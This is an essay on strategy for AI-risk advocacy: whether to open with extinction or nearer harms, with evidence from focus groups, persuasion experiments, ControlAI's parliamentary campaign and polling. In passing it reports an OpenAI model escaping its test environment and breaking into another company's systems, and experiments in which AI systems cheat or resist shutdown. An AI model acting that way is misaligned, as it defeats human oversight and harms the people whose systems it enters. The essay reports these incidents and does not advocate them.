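How much this matters depends on the policy demand. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules could start as a response to chatbot suicides and later help with catastrophic risks. They add that this won't happen automatically and that a campaign could stall at age restrictions. Britain offers a partial precedent. Public anger over a teenager's death helped produce the Online Safety Act, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. But even the essay that uses this example calls the step from there to rules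 for the most advanced systems unproven.

A ban on superintelligence is a much harder case. It wouldn't lower electricity bills, and chatbots can harm children without being superintelligent. People who joined for those reasons would need a separate reason to support the ban.

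## Which message should come first

Extinction warnings don't seem to reduce concern about nearer harms, so an advocate can talk about both, but she has to start with one. Some start with jobs, children or scams and bring up extinction once the audience trusts them. Others start by saying that AI could kill everyone, and mention smaller harms only as evidence.

Advocates can start with a claim people already believe and build up to one they don't, which works only if people accept the later claim too. If they start with the gravest claim instead, people may stop listening. Nate Soares prefers to start with the gravest claim, and in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* he accuses many people in the AI safety community of being far too cowardly about what they say.

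The better choice also depends on whether the advocate gets a second chance to speak. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people would keep listening after a message about jobs, but only 50% after a message about extinction. If she starts with extinction, she can give the full argument to the 50% who stay. If she starts with jobs, she can give it to the 80%, but only if she reaches them again. If she reaches fewer than 62.5% of them (0.5 ÷ 0.8), starting with extinction would have been better. She will reach nearly all of them in a half-hour talk but hardly any with a video clip that people scroll past, so building up from jobs to extinction suits long talks better than short clips.

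### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the effect of order by giving all participants the same two messages, half with nearer harms first and half with extinction first. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI risk, or one that varies the quality of the first argument.

Some studies come close to testing the order of messages. Soares's Harvard talk is a fair example of starting with the gravest claim, and it raised people's estimates of the risk. But everyone heard the same talk, so the results can't show whether a different opening would have worked better. The audience was also unusually concerned to begin with. Before the talk, 73% strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, while only about 40% agreed at all in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates cited by Kestin and Soares.

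The survey in the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* showed US voters unattributed quotes about AI from well-known people, in random order so that no particular sequence would affect the results. If each voter read several quotes, someone with the data could check whether voters rated a quote differently when an alarming one came just before it. This would take little work, but it wouldn't show much about weak reasoning because the quotes also differ in subject and in which side they take.

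### The dial tests

The most relevant evidence on building up comes from focus groups. Engagious, an American company that tests political messages, ran two rounds of them in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen, so the researchers can see which lines they like. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script in four parts:

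1. Current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with a real example of an AI system getting out of control.
3. Future problems, such as people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Policies, such as government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

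Engagious had expected the order to matter. It planned to start with worries people already had, then use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks. In the first round, the main reason the script gave for taking those risks seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

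Between the rounds, more details emerged about the incident that summer in which an OpenAI model left its test environment and broke into another company's systems. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. The claims that followed, which had sounded like scaremongering in the first round, now seemed plausible.

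Both scripts built up from current problems to catastrophe, so the order can't explain why the second did better. The first round suggests that a gradual build-up isn't enough by itself. The build-up may still have helped, because people might have dismissed the incident if they had heard about it before anything familiar. To test this, Engagious would have needed a group that heard the parts in a different order.

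The real example is the most likely reason for the improvement, but it wasn't the only change. The new script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. Admitting the resemblance may have stopped some of them from using it as an objection. Engagious also dropped the claim that AI is making people dumber, because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. The new script said instead that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Engagious doesn't publish the number of participants or the dial scores, so the "sizable persuasive effect" it reports is hard to assess.

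An experiment with four groups could separate the two explanations. Half the participants would hear about nearer harms first and half about extinction first, and half of each would also hear about the real incident. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting a 3-point effect of either the order or the incident on p(doom) would take about 556 people per group, or 2,222 in all. Testing whether the effect of order differs by 3 points with and without the incident would take four times as many, nearly 8,900. That comparison matters because the order may be less important once people have a real example.

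The order may also affect support for policies less than it affects beliefs. In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which more people supported safety standards than feared for human survival. Conservatives preferred specific rules to the idea of "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. But none of the six policies was a ban on superintelligence, and people may need to believe in the catastrophe before they support such a ban.

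Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development, which it says contained many weak arguments. Participants didn't believe much of what the script promised about health, food and the economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem. So people reject some weak arguments about AI, at least when the promises sound too good to be true. If the same groups heard both scripts, the pro-development script may have made the safety script look better by contrast.

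### The argument for starting with nearer harms

The technology founder whose essay relied on the British mobilisation scores also has a political argument for starting with nearer harms. It goes roughly like this:

1. Most people want rules for AI, but governments are slow to pass them and the industry lobbies against them.
2. Lobbying works best while an issue is technical and obscure. It works less well once the issue starts to decide votes.
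3. Nearer harms get more people to act, and politicians respond to people who act.
4. Laws that begin with a narrow harm can grow to cover larger ones.
5. People who get involved can learn. A parent who is worried about AI companions may come to understand why companies can't make them reliably safe, and then what that means for more powerful systems.

Only the last step is about the order of arguments, and I would expect it to work for some harms and not others.

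A companion chatbot that harms a child despite its developer's efforts is direct evidence for premise 3, that developers have no reliable way to choose a system's goals. Noise from a data centre isn't evidence for any of the six premises. Advocates who want to start with nearer harms and move on to the larger argument could therefore choose harms that are also evidence for that argument. Nobody seems to have tested whether a parent who worries about companion chatbots goes on to worry about more powerful systems.

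For step 4, the founder points to California, where anger over data privacy led legislators to pass a law in one week to avoid a tougher ballot measure. Voters later extended the law, and about twenty other states now have similar ones. This is a real precedent, but the founder chose it because it succeeded. The founder also admits in the essay that years of public pressure for gun control have mostly failed.

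The founder accepts that starting with extinction can work with lawmakers, as ControlAI's meetings with British parliamentarians suggest, but thinks it is failing with the public. The essay cites surveys by the Seismic Foundation in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while extinction messages became more common. Many other things could have caused that fall, and recent polls show that many Americans fear for human survival.

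### Replies to the argument

One campaigner changed their mind about this question after thinking about it for about a year at PauseAI. They had expected people who joined for other reasons to become concerned about extinction risk later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But those people were hard to recruit. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, and nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright didn't get much attention either.

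One person's experience with a shared Facebook post is weak evidence, but it suggests that people angry about one harm won't necessarily join a group set up to prevent another. The campaigner now wants extinction at the centre of every protest, even when the protest is about something smaller. For example, when PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken its safety commitments, the signs and speeches all included extinction as a main reason to care.

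Another reply is that advocates who hide their main concern may get policies that address only the concerns they mention. Leaving out extinction can also mislead listeners about how bad the advocates expect things to get. A speaker can avoid this by mentioning extinction briefly at the start and coming back to it later, though nobody seems to have tested this approach either.

Public attitudes may also have changed since some of this advice was written. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a post by a volunteer who campaigned for politicians who favour AI safety, says that voters became willing to discuss existential risk over about six months. Some readers doubted this. One thought the voters meant AI risk in a broader sense. Another objection was that a serious attempt to stop AI would now cause a recession, which would divide people who fear for their jobs from people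 who fear extinction.

Advocates also have less control over what people hear first than participants in this debate assume. After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, The Straits Times reported. Many Americans will have heard from the news that AI could cause human extinction before any campaigner reaches them. With those people, an advocate who starts with jobs is changing the subject rather than preparing them for that idea, and may need to explain why.

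### Small requests and large ones

Advocates can choose the order of their demands as well as their claims. The *foot-in-the-door* technique starts with a small request and follows it with a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments in 1966. In one, a caller asked Californian housewives a few questions about soap, and three days later asked whether five or six men could spend two hours listing the products in their cupboards. About 53% of these women agreed, compared with 22% of those who got only the second request.

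In the other experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Only 17% of people agreed when this was the first request. Among people whom the researchers had earlier asked to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. An earlier request to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful raised agreement to about 47%, even though it had nothing to do with driving.

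That last result gives reason to hope that signing a petition about deepfakes will make people more willing to sign one about superintelligence. The usual explanation is that people who have done a small favour start to see themselves as the sort of person who helps. But hardly anybody opposes safe driving, so the residents didn't have to change their minds about anything. Many people who would sign a petition about deepfakes don't believe that AI could cause extinction, and signing it gives them no reason to believe that.

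According to *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, the effect also requires that people feel free to refuse the first request and have no outside reason, such as a reward, to accept it. Studies haven't replicated the effect consistently. A small act can even have the opposite result, known as slacktivism, in which someone who has liked a post feels they have done their share.

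In the *door-in-the-face* technique, a person makes a request so large that people refuse, then makes a smaller one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half of them agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the zoo request.

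Cialdini argues that this works because people feel they should return a concession. In a second experiment, 55% agreed to the smaller request when the same person made both requests. When a different person made the smaller request, only about 11% agreed, fewer than the 32% who agreed when it was the only request. Each group had only about 20 people, so the technique may not really backfire when the speaker changes, but it clearly didn't help. An advocate who asks for a ban and then settles for safety testing might benefit. A think tank that asks for safety testing after StopAI has demanded a ban probably wouldn't, at least not for this reason.

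Meta-analyses have found much smaller effects than the original experiments, with average correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for both techniques. A correlation of 0.1 means that about 55% of people agree instead of 45%. A 2012 meta-analysis by Feeley, Anker and Aloe found that door-in-the-face made people more likely to say yes, but not reliably more likely to do what they had agreed to. Campaigners who count pledges could easily overestimate how well the technique works.

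### Radical tactics and radical claims

A *radical flank effect* occurs when one group's large demand or disruptive protest changes support for a more moderate group in the same movement. The effect is positive if the moderates gain support and negative if they lose it.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about a campaign group whose goals and tactics the researchers varied at random, then about a moderate group that was described the same way to everyone. This makes it an order experiment and one of the best available models for a study of AI risk.

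The first experiment was about animal rights. The first group had either a moderate agenda of better farms and less meat-eating or a radical one of ending all use of animals for food. Its members used either moderate tactics, marching and holding teach-ins, or radical ones, blocking traffic and pouring blood and entrails over delivery trucks, with some calling for violence. The table shows average support for the second group afterwards.

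| First group's goals | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| Radical | 5.12 | 5.17 |

Overall, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The second experiment, on climate change, found an effect of about the same size, and people also became slightly more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. Radical goals did not reliably change support for the moderate group, although they made people identify with it more.

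People who warn about extinction mostly combine a radical claim with peaceful tactics, which puts them in the bottom left cell of the table. The score in that cell is 0.22 higher than in the one above, but the difference could easily be due to chance. So there is little evidence here that radical claims help a movement's moderates, and none that they hurt them.

Support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when its goals were radical, and from 3.94 to 2.99 when its tactics were. Asking people to give up meat altogether apparently reduced support more than the entrails did. Calling for a ban on superintelligence may lose a group less support, since people wouldn't have to change their diets, and respondents to the AI Policy Institute poll preferred a ban to no regulation by a wide margin.

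Participants read about the second group straight after the first, and Simpson and colleagues point out that this may favour contrast. With a longer gap, people might remember only that the movement seemed extreme, and judge the moderates more harshly.

In *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024), participants read about a moderate group first and a radical one second, then rated both. In a British experiment with 485 people, about a protest over university catering, support for the moderates was about 0.5 standard deviations higher when the other group was violent. In an American experiment with 455 people, about fracking, the moderates had no reliable gain, but support for the violent group was about 0.5 standard deviations lower than when both groups were violent. The British result suggests that moderates can benefit from the comparison even when people read about them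 first. Both experiments varied only the groups' tactics, so they can't show what happens when the radicals differ only in making a more alarming claim.

Social Change Lab found a similar result in a real campaign. In November 2022, it surveyed 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, spent a week blocking the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. They didn't become more supportive of climate policies. Their support fell slightly as awareness rose, but that could be due to chance. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and the UN climate conference took place at the same time, so the protest may not have caused the change. The result is still relevant to advocates of AI regulation because support rose for an organisation but not for the policies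 it campaigns for.

Extreme tactics can also damage the movement that uses them. In six earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reported in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), participants gave less support to movements that blocked highways or vandalised property, mainly because they identified with them less. In five of the experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause. This is compatible with the later findings, because a moderate group can gain from comparison with radicals while the radicals and the cause both lose support. Campaigners who count on the radical flank effect should therefore check support for the policy as well as for the moderates.

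The closest evidence on radical demands without radical tactics comes from a French experiment in Espinosa and Treich's *Moderate Versus Radical NGOs* (2021). Participants read the same information about farm animals, followed by a call either to eat less meat and treat animals better or to stop using animals altogether. A control group read neither. According to Faunalytics' *Moderate Vs. Radical Messaging In NGOs*, the 307 participants were mostly women of about 22, and 91% of them ate meat.

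The moderate text weakened people's justifications for eating meat by 5.2%, and the radical text weakened them by 3.4%. But the radical text also seemed to make people less willing to donate, sign petitions or subscribe to a newsletter, by about 6.4% compared with the control group. The moderate text had almost no effect on these actions. Espinosa and Treich think the radical demand annoyed people enough to outweigh its effect on their beliefs.

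The evidence for this backlash is weak, since the effect was significant only at the 10% level. The backlash also concerned a habit that nearly all the participants would have had to give up. A ban on superintelligence mostly restricts a few companies, so it may annoy the public less, except for people who think it would take away their jobs or let China win.

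## What campaigns and meetings with lawmakers show

Unlike the students and survey panels in most of these experiments, lawmakers can question an advocate in person and have to think about how voters and colleagues will react. Advocates have held hundreds of meetings with lawmakers and their staff, and some say that plain talk about extinction was received much better than they had been warned it would be. However, nobody randomly assigned the lawmakers to hear different messages.

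### Soares's case for speaking plainly

Soares argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if an advocate seems ashamed of it. He thinks they are more likely to take it seriously if she talks about it as a serious problem that many experts recognise. He also thinks that people become suspicious when an advocate describes an enormous danger but makes a small demand. If she says that everyone may die and then asks companies to file a yearly report, she sounds as if she has another motive.

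Soares wants people to be frank about the danger without being rude. An advocate can tell a senator what she believes, add that he doesn't have to agree, and offer to work with him where their interests overlap. Soares objects when someone who fears superintelligence talks only about terrorists making bioweapons because that is easier to say.

He describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was self-improving AI wiping out humanity, which could start in as little as three years.

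The guests had misjudged the official, who was already worried. Their caution was unnecessary, but the story doesn't show that blunt speech changes minds. Officials who have dinner with Soares are also probably more interested in AI than most officials.

The endorsements for his book with Yudkowsky are better evidence, and he openly describes how he collected them. Few celebrities replied when he emailed them without an introduction. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book privately. He did much better with people he could reach through a loose personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. Soares and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of everyone they approached, but it soon became too chaotic to use, so nobody can calculate an overall success rate.

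He does give figures for national security professionals. Of the seven he approached, five strongly praised the book, one gave a qualified statement and one said they didn't have time. Even if those seven were a random sample, the share of the profession who would praise the book could be anywhere from 29% to 96%. They were also responding to a whole book, so they may have liked the detailed reasoning more than the blunt conclusion.

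### The argument over SB 1047

Soares also disagrees with a friend about SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to Soares, the bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While the friend and others were drafting it, Soares advised them to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. They didn't take his advice, and legislators then weakened the bill further.

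The friend concluded from the veto that Soares had been wrong and that a milder, slightly less controversial bill might have become law. Soares thought the veto supported him. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would protect the biggest technology companies from new competitors. Both treated AI as an ordinary industry, which Soares took as evidence that politicians had never understood that the bill was about extinction.

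A result favours one explanation over another only if that explanation made it more likely:

odds after = odds before × P(veto | bill too bold) ÷ P(veto | bill too timid)

If a veto had a 70% chance under either explanation, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Soares likewise writes that the evidence fitted both views and so gave no reason to prefer either. The friend later said that the book's endorsements were slightly changing their view of what politicians would accept. But the friend still wasn't sure that the bill should have been bolder, because what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

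Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, asked in the comments who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had expected a bolder bill to be *less* likely to pass but better for the public conversation. He admitted that this might be hindsight.

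That reply mostly removes the disagreement, because a bolder bill could have lost votes in the legislature while convincing more people of the danger. The drafters wanted policy support, while Soares cared more about belief. Shlegeris still thinks that SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover. Soares thinks it did harm by giving the impression that annual reports could more or less solve the problem.

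They also disagree about why politicians have become more receptive. Shlegeris attributes the change almost entirely to improvements in AI. Soares says that congressional staff were already receptive to him in the summer of 2023, and that experiments in which AI systems cheat or resist shutdown have helped as much as better capabilities. If either is right, any message, even a timid one, would have been easier to get across in 2025 than in 2023.

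### Sounding sure, and working as a moderate

Shlegeris agrees that advocates shouldn't seem ashamed, but thinks it is a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and may feel less free to ask why the speaker holds the belief. Shlegeris tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, such as that AI is a huge deal, and which are harder, such as that an AI might want to take our stuff. Soares answered that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He thinks advocates lose sight of a simple point they do find obvious, that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

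Other readers pointed out that people can speak plainly without making an extreme claim. One agreed with Soares about embarrassment but doesn't believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. That reader would say just as plainly that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another, who puts the risk at about 25%, can't honestly say just that the race should stop, because some ways of stopping it could make things much worse. The reader gave the example of Iranian leftists who said that the Shah's regime had to go but didn't get the government they wanted.

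*An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025) argues that an advocate's audience affects the quality of their reasoning. Shlegeris uses *radicals* for people who campaign for costly restrictions on AI, and *moderates* for people like himself, who look for cheap safety measures that AI companies might adopt. He spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff, who know the subject well and judge him harshly if he bluffs. He can add caveats without losing their attention, and he expects some of the staff to change his mind. Radicals, he says, mostly speak to people who know little about AI and won't notice a weak argument.

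The studies of argument quality give this some support. The Nijmegen students missed bad inferences, while some of the AI experts in Field's survey attacked the reasoning they had read. A campaigner whose audience never objects could repeat a weak argument for years without finding out that it is weak. Testing the argument first on a few sceptical engineers would take little effort.

Shlegeris admits that moderates can become too friendly with AI companies, and that better habits of thought don't make their strategy right. Yudkowsky replied that wanting to seem moderate also produces bad reasoning. He thinks people connected to the funder Open Philanthropy chose estimates of around 2050 for human-level AI and about 5% for the risk of catastrophe because they sounded reasonable. Another reader answered that people can pursue moderate strategies without holding moderate beliefs. But if Yudkowsky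 is right about those estimates, trying to sound careful can lead people to make weak arguments.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, a group that wants to stop companies building superintelligence, has come closest to putting Soares's advice into practice. In December 2024 it began emailing British politicians who had never heard of it, asking to brief them about extinction risk. By 5 May 2026, its statement had signatures from 125 politicians from several parties. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three of its staff worked on parliamentary advocacy.

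These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment co-written by lgonza. It isn't independent, because its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and because ControlAI could comment on the draft. The assessment discloses all this and invites criticism.

ControlAI's statement makes a serious claim in wording that is fairly easy to sign. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have stated that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A politician can agree that they said so without sharing their view. The statement also says directly that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it calls on Britain to introduce the binding rules the government had already promised for the most powerful AI systems.

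That demand is bigger than an annual report but much smaller than a ban. About half (48.5%) of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a briefing. Soares might expect such a modest demand to make politicians suspicious, but if it did, the campaign still won a lot of support.

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. By its count, ControlAI recruited about 94 politicians a year, more than nearly all the others. But nearly two thirds of ControlAI's total are members of the Lords and the smaller legislatures. Some of the other campaigns counted only MPs, and limiting the comparison to MPs changes the result.

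| Campaign | What politicians supported | MPs | Time | MPs per year | Parliamentary staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on extinction risk and binding rules | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | A motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 | 10–20 |

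ControlAI's rate is still good for a new issue. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began, and 61% of the public already wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge started. When ControlAI started, the assessors could find only one sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, US Congressman Ted Lieu. So ControlAI has shown that politicians will listen to talk of extinction, and that many will sign a statement about it.

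It is harder to say why the politicians signed. The assessors can't separate the effect of ControlAI's strategy from its skill in carrying it out, and they accept that some politicians might have reached similar views anyway. They still call ControlAI clearly the major contributor, because lawmakers outside Britain haven't acknowledged extinction risk as strongly. That conclusion is fair for the signatures, since nobody would have signed the statement if ControlAI hadn't written it, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the politicians' beliefs.

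Some signatures may have had little to do with the briefings. If each of the roughly 160 meetings had been with one unconvinced politician, a 48.5% success rate would give about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so would have come from people who signed by email, or in person before the meeting began. The campaign's supporters also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which the assessors credit with only five to ten signatures.

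ControlAI can also cite two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment names superintelligence as a security threat and would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, so it is the kind of law Soares wanted. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it in March 2026, but the Commons had not yet considered it when the assessment came out. A vote would test Soares's advice better than the signatures do.

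### Whether people just need to hear the case

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, thinks that advocates worry too much about persuasion. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (February 2026) he divides the work into four steps:

1. Get people's attention.
2. Tell them about the danger.
3. Persuade them to care.
4. Get them to act.

Alfour calls the third step the easiest, because people naturally care about staying alive. In his experience, most lawmakers and members of the public have never heard that AI could cause extinction, so nobody has had a chance to persuade them. He thinks advocates who worry about which ideas sound respectable are solving the wrong problem. If he is right, telling more people about the risk matters more than refining the argument.

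*The current bottleneck is political will* estimates that at least a third of the policymakers its author has met in international forums don't know that serious people see a big problem with AI. But 40 members of the US Congress have now publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

The claim holds up less well for the American public. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025. That question was about AI in general, so some of those people may have heard only about chatbots. By autumn 2026, though, most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, so many people now know about the warnings, even if they don't know the reasoning behind them.

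ControlAI had 112 supporters in February 2026, but one commenter counted only 35 of the 650 MPs among them and wasn't impressed. A parliamentary motion had attracted 33 MPs that month, which the commenter took as a sign that a fair number of MPs generally dislike AI and will readily sign a statement against it. The commenter looked up what five of the signatories had said about AI and found that one had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images made by Grok, or the climate impact of data centres. MPs like these may have signed because they want AI regulated for reasons other than superintelligence.

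Another reader distinguished real political action from fake, arguing that a lawmaker may sign a vague statement after one meeting but has to believe in the danger to vote for a law that costs companies a lot of money. Alfour asked what would count as real, since he wants each request to be harder than the last. The reader had already given an example, and ControlAI's amendment comes close to it.

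About half of the politicians ControlAI briefed didn't sign, which also suggests that persuasion isn't automatic. Nobody has reported what those politicians think now. Some may have been persuaded but reluctant to sign anything. Others may have found the case silly and become less willing to hear it again, which is the harm that people worried about inoculation expect. Alfour's advice to reach as many people as possible depends on few people reacting this way.

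ControlAI had earlier run short campaigns on deepfakes, the EU's AI law and the Bletchley summit that mentioned extinction among many other things. It then raised money for a sustained campaign on superintelligence and extinction. Alfour says that this campaign began with traditional methods, whose results were unclear, and that things started to improve when ControlAI began briefing politicians directly and asking for their public support. The focus on extinction came before that change, so it can't explain the improvement by itself. One reader called the deepfakes campaign misleading, saying it cherry-picked statistics and exaggerated the harm. Alfour disagreed and said that the arguments were in a longer report on the campaign's website. If the reader is right, the deepfakes campaign combined a milder claim than extinction with a weaker argument, so comparing it with the later work couldn't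 separate their effects.

### Small marches and a narrow movement

Campaigns have gathered signatures from politicians faster than they have drawn crowds. About 300 people joined PauseAI's London march in February 2026, the largest protest yet to deal only with the risks of AI. Roughly half of them came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with harms AI is already causing. About a year earlier, no PauseAI protest in Britain had drawn 50 people, so turnout has grown quickly.

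The Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in March. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes them as mostly men and nearly all white, with signs that outsiders would struggle to understand, such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". The article argues that the movement stayed small because it talked mainly to researchers, executives and officials, and that it needs people who care about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. When 17 prominent AI safety experts were surveyed two years earlier about the field's biggest mistakes, they complained mainly that its arguments were too theoretical and its members too insular.

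Anton Leicht, a commentator quoted in the article, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks a movement that tries to please everybody would end up dropping the issue of extinction, and that a badly run one could damage the field's reputation for expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will deal with AI anyway, and that whoever organises will shape the laws. ControlAI's record suggests that a small group can get lawmakers to listen without a mass movement, at least in Britain, but ControlAI hasn't yet shown that such a group can get a law passed.

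Low turnout doesn't show that people have rejected the argument, since they may never have heard about the march, or may have agreed with it and stayed at home. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, thinks people already dislike where AI is going, so the task is to persuade them that they can make a difference.

Sherman's blunt speech has also backfired. The Center for AI Safety parted with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. We can't tell from these two cases how often frank warnings lead to violence, but advocates who judge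 their message by signatures and endorsements wouldn't notice this kind of harm.

### Has concern about losing control fallen?

If extinction warnings were backfiring on a large scale, polls should show it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says they do, because the Seismic Foundation reported that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

The essay mentions a survey that Seismic carried out in June 2025 of more than 10,000 people, about 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. A single survey can't show a change over two years, so at least one of the two figures must come from somewhere else. The essay doesn't give the questions or the earlier sample.

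Seismic's own publications don't describe a collapse. *On the Razor's Edge*, Seismic Foundation's press release for the survey, said that concern about AI was about to reach the mainstream. Four months later, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60%, and cited the same survey among their sources. They added that some other polls suggested a decline in concern about harm from AI. The drop from 67% to 36% may therefore come from comparing two different questions.

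It could also come from counting the answers differently. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025, 31% were extremely concerned, 27% very concerned and another 27% somewhat concerned. A reporter could put the share who were concerned at 85%, at 58% by leaving out "somewhat", or at 31% by counting only the top answer. Someone who compared 58% from one poll with 31% from another would think concern had nearly halved, even if nobody had changed their mind.

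Polls that repeat the same question are more useful. New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025) traces the Pew trend described earlier back to 2021. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) compares American attitudes with those from a year earlier.

| Poll | What it measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Figure credited to Seismic | Concern about losing control of AI, wording not given | 67% to 36% in two years |
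| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025 |
| Fathom | Concern about AI in general | 30% to 33% in a year |
| YouGov, liberals | Concern about AI ending humanity | 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 |
| YouGov, conservatives | Concern about AI ending humanity | 45% in 2023 to 44% in 2026 |

None of the repeated questions shows close to a halving. Fathom's rise is barely larger than sampling error, and positive feelings about AI also rose that year, from 32% to 36%, so fewer people may have been undecided. Only YouGov asked about extinction. All these polls were American, so they can't rule out a fall in the European countries that Seismic surveyed.

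AI may also be moving up the public's list of problems, though the two surveys that suggest this covered different countries and asked different questions, so they don't reliably measure change. In Seismic's 2025 survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their main concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included AI development, putting it ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media (2026).

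Even a perfect series of polls couldn't show whether good or bad arguments were responsible, because Americans heard both during these years, along with a lot of other news about AI.

### How a campaign could test its own message

No campaign has reported giving a weak argument to some lawmakers and a strong one to others, or changing the order of the arguments for half of them. ControlAI gave one kind of briefing to politicians who had agreed to meet it, and Soares's readers all received the same book. So when a meeting goes well, the reason could be the argument, the speaker, the news that week or the lawmaker's existing opinion.

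A campaign could find out by randomising, but meetings are too few. If ControlAI had opened half of its 160 briefings with extinction and half with nearer harms, there would have been 80 in each group. With about half of the politicians signing, the rule of thumb used earlier gives

√(16 × 0.25 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.22

so ControlAI could reliably have detected only a difference of about 22 percentage points, such as 37% signing against 59%. Even a large effect of the opening could have gone unnoticed.

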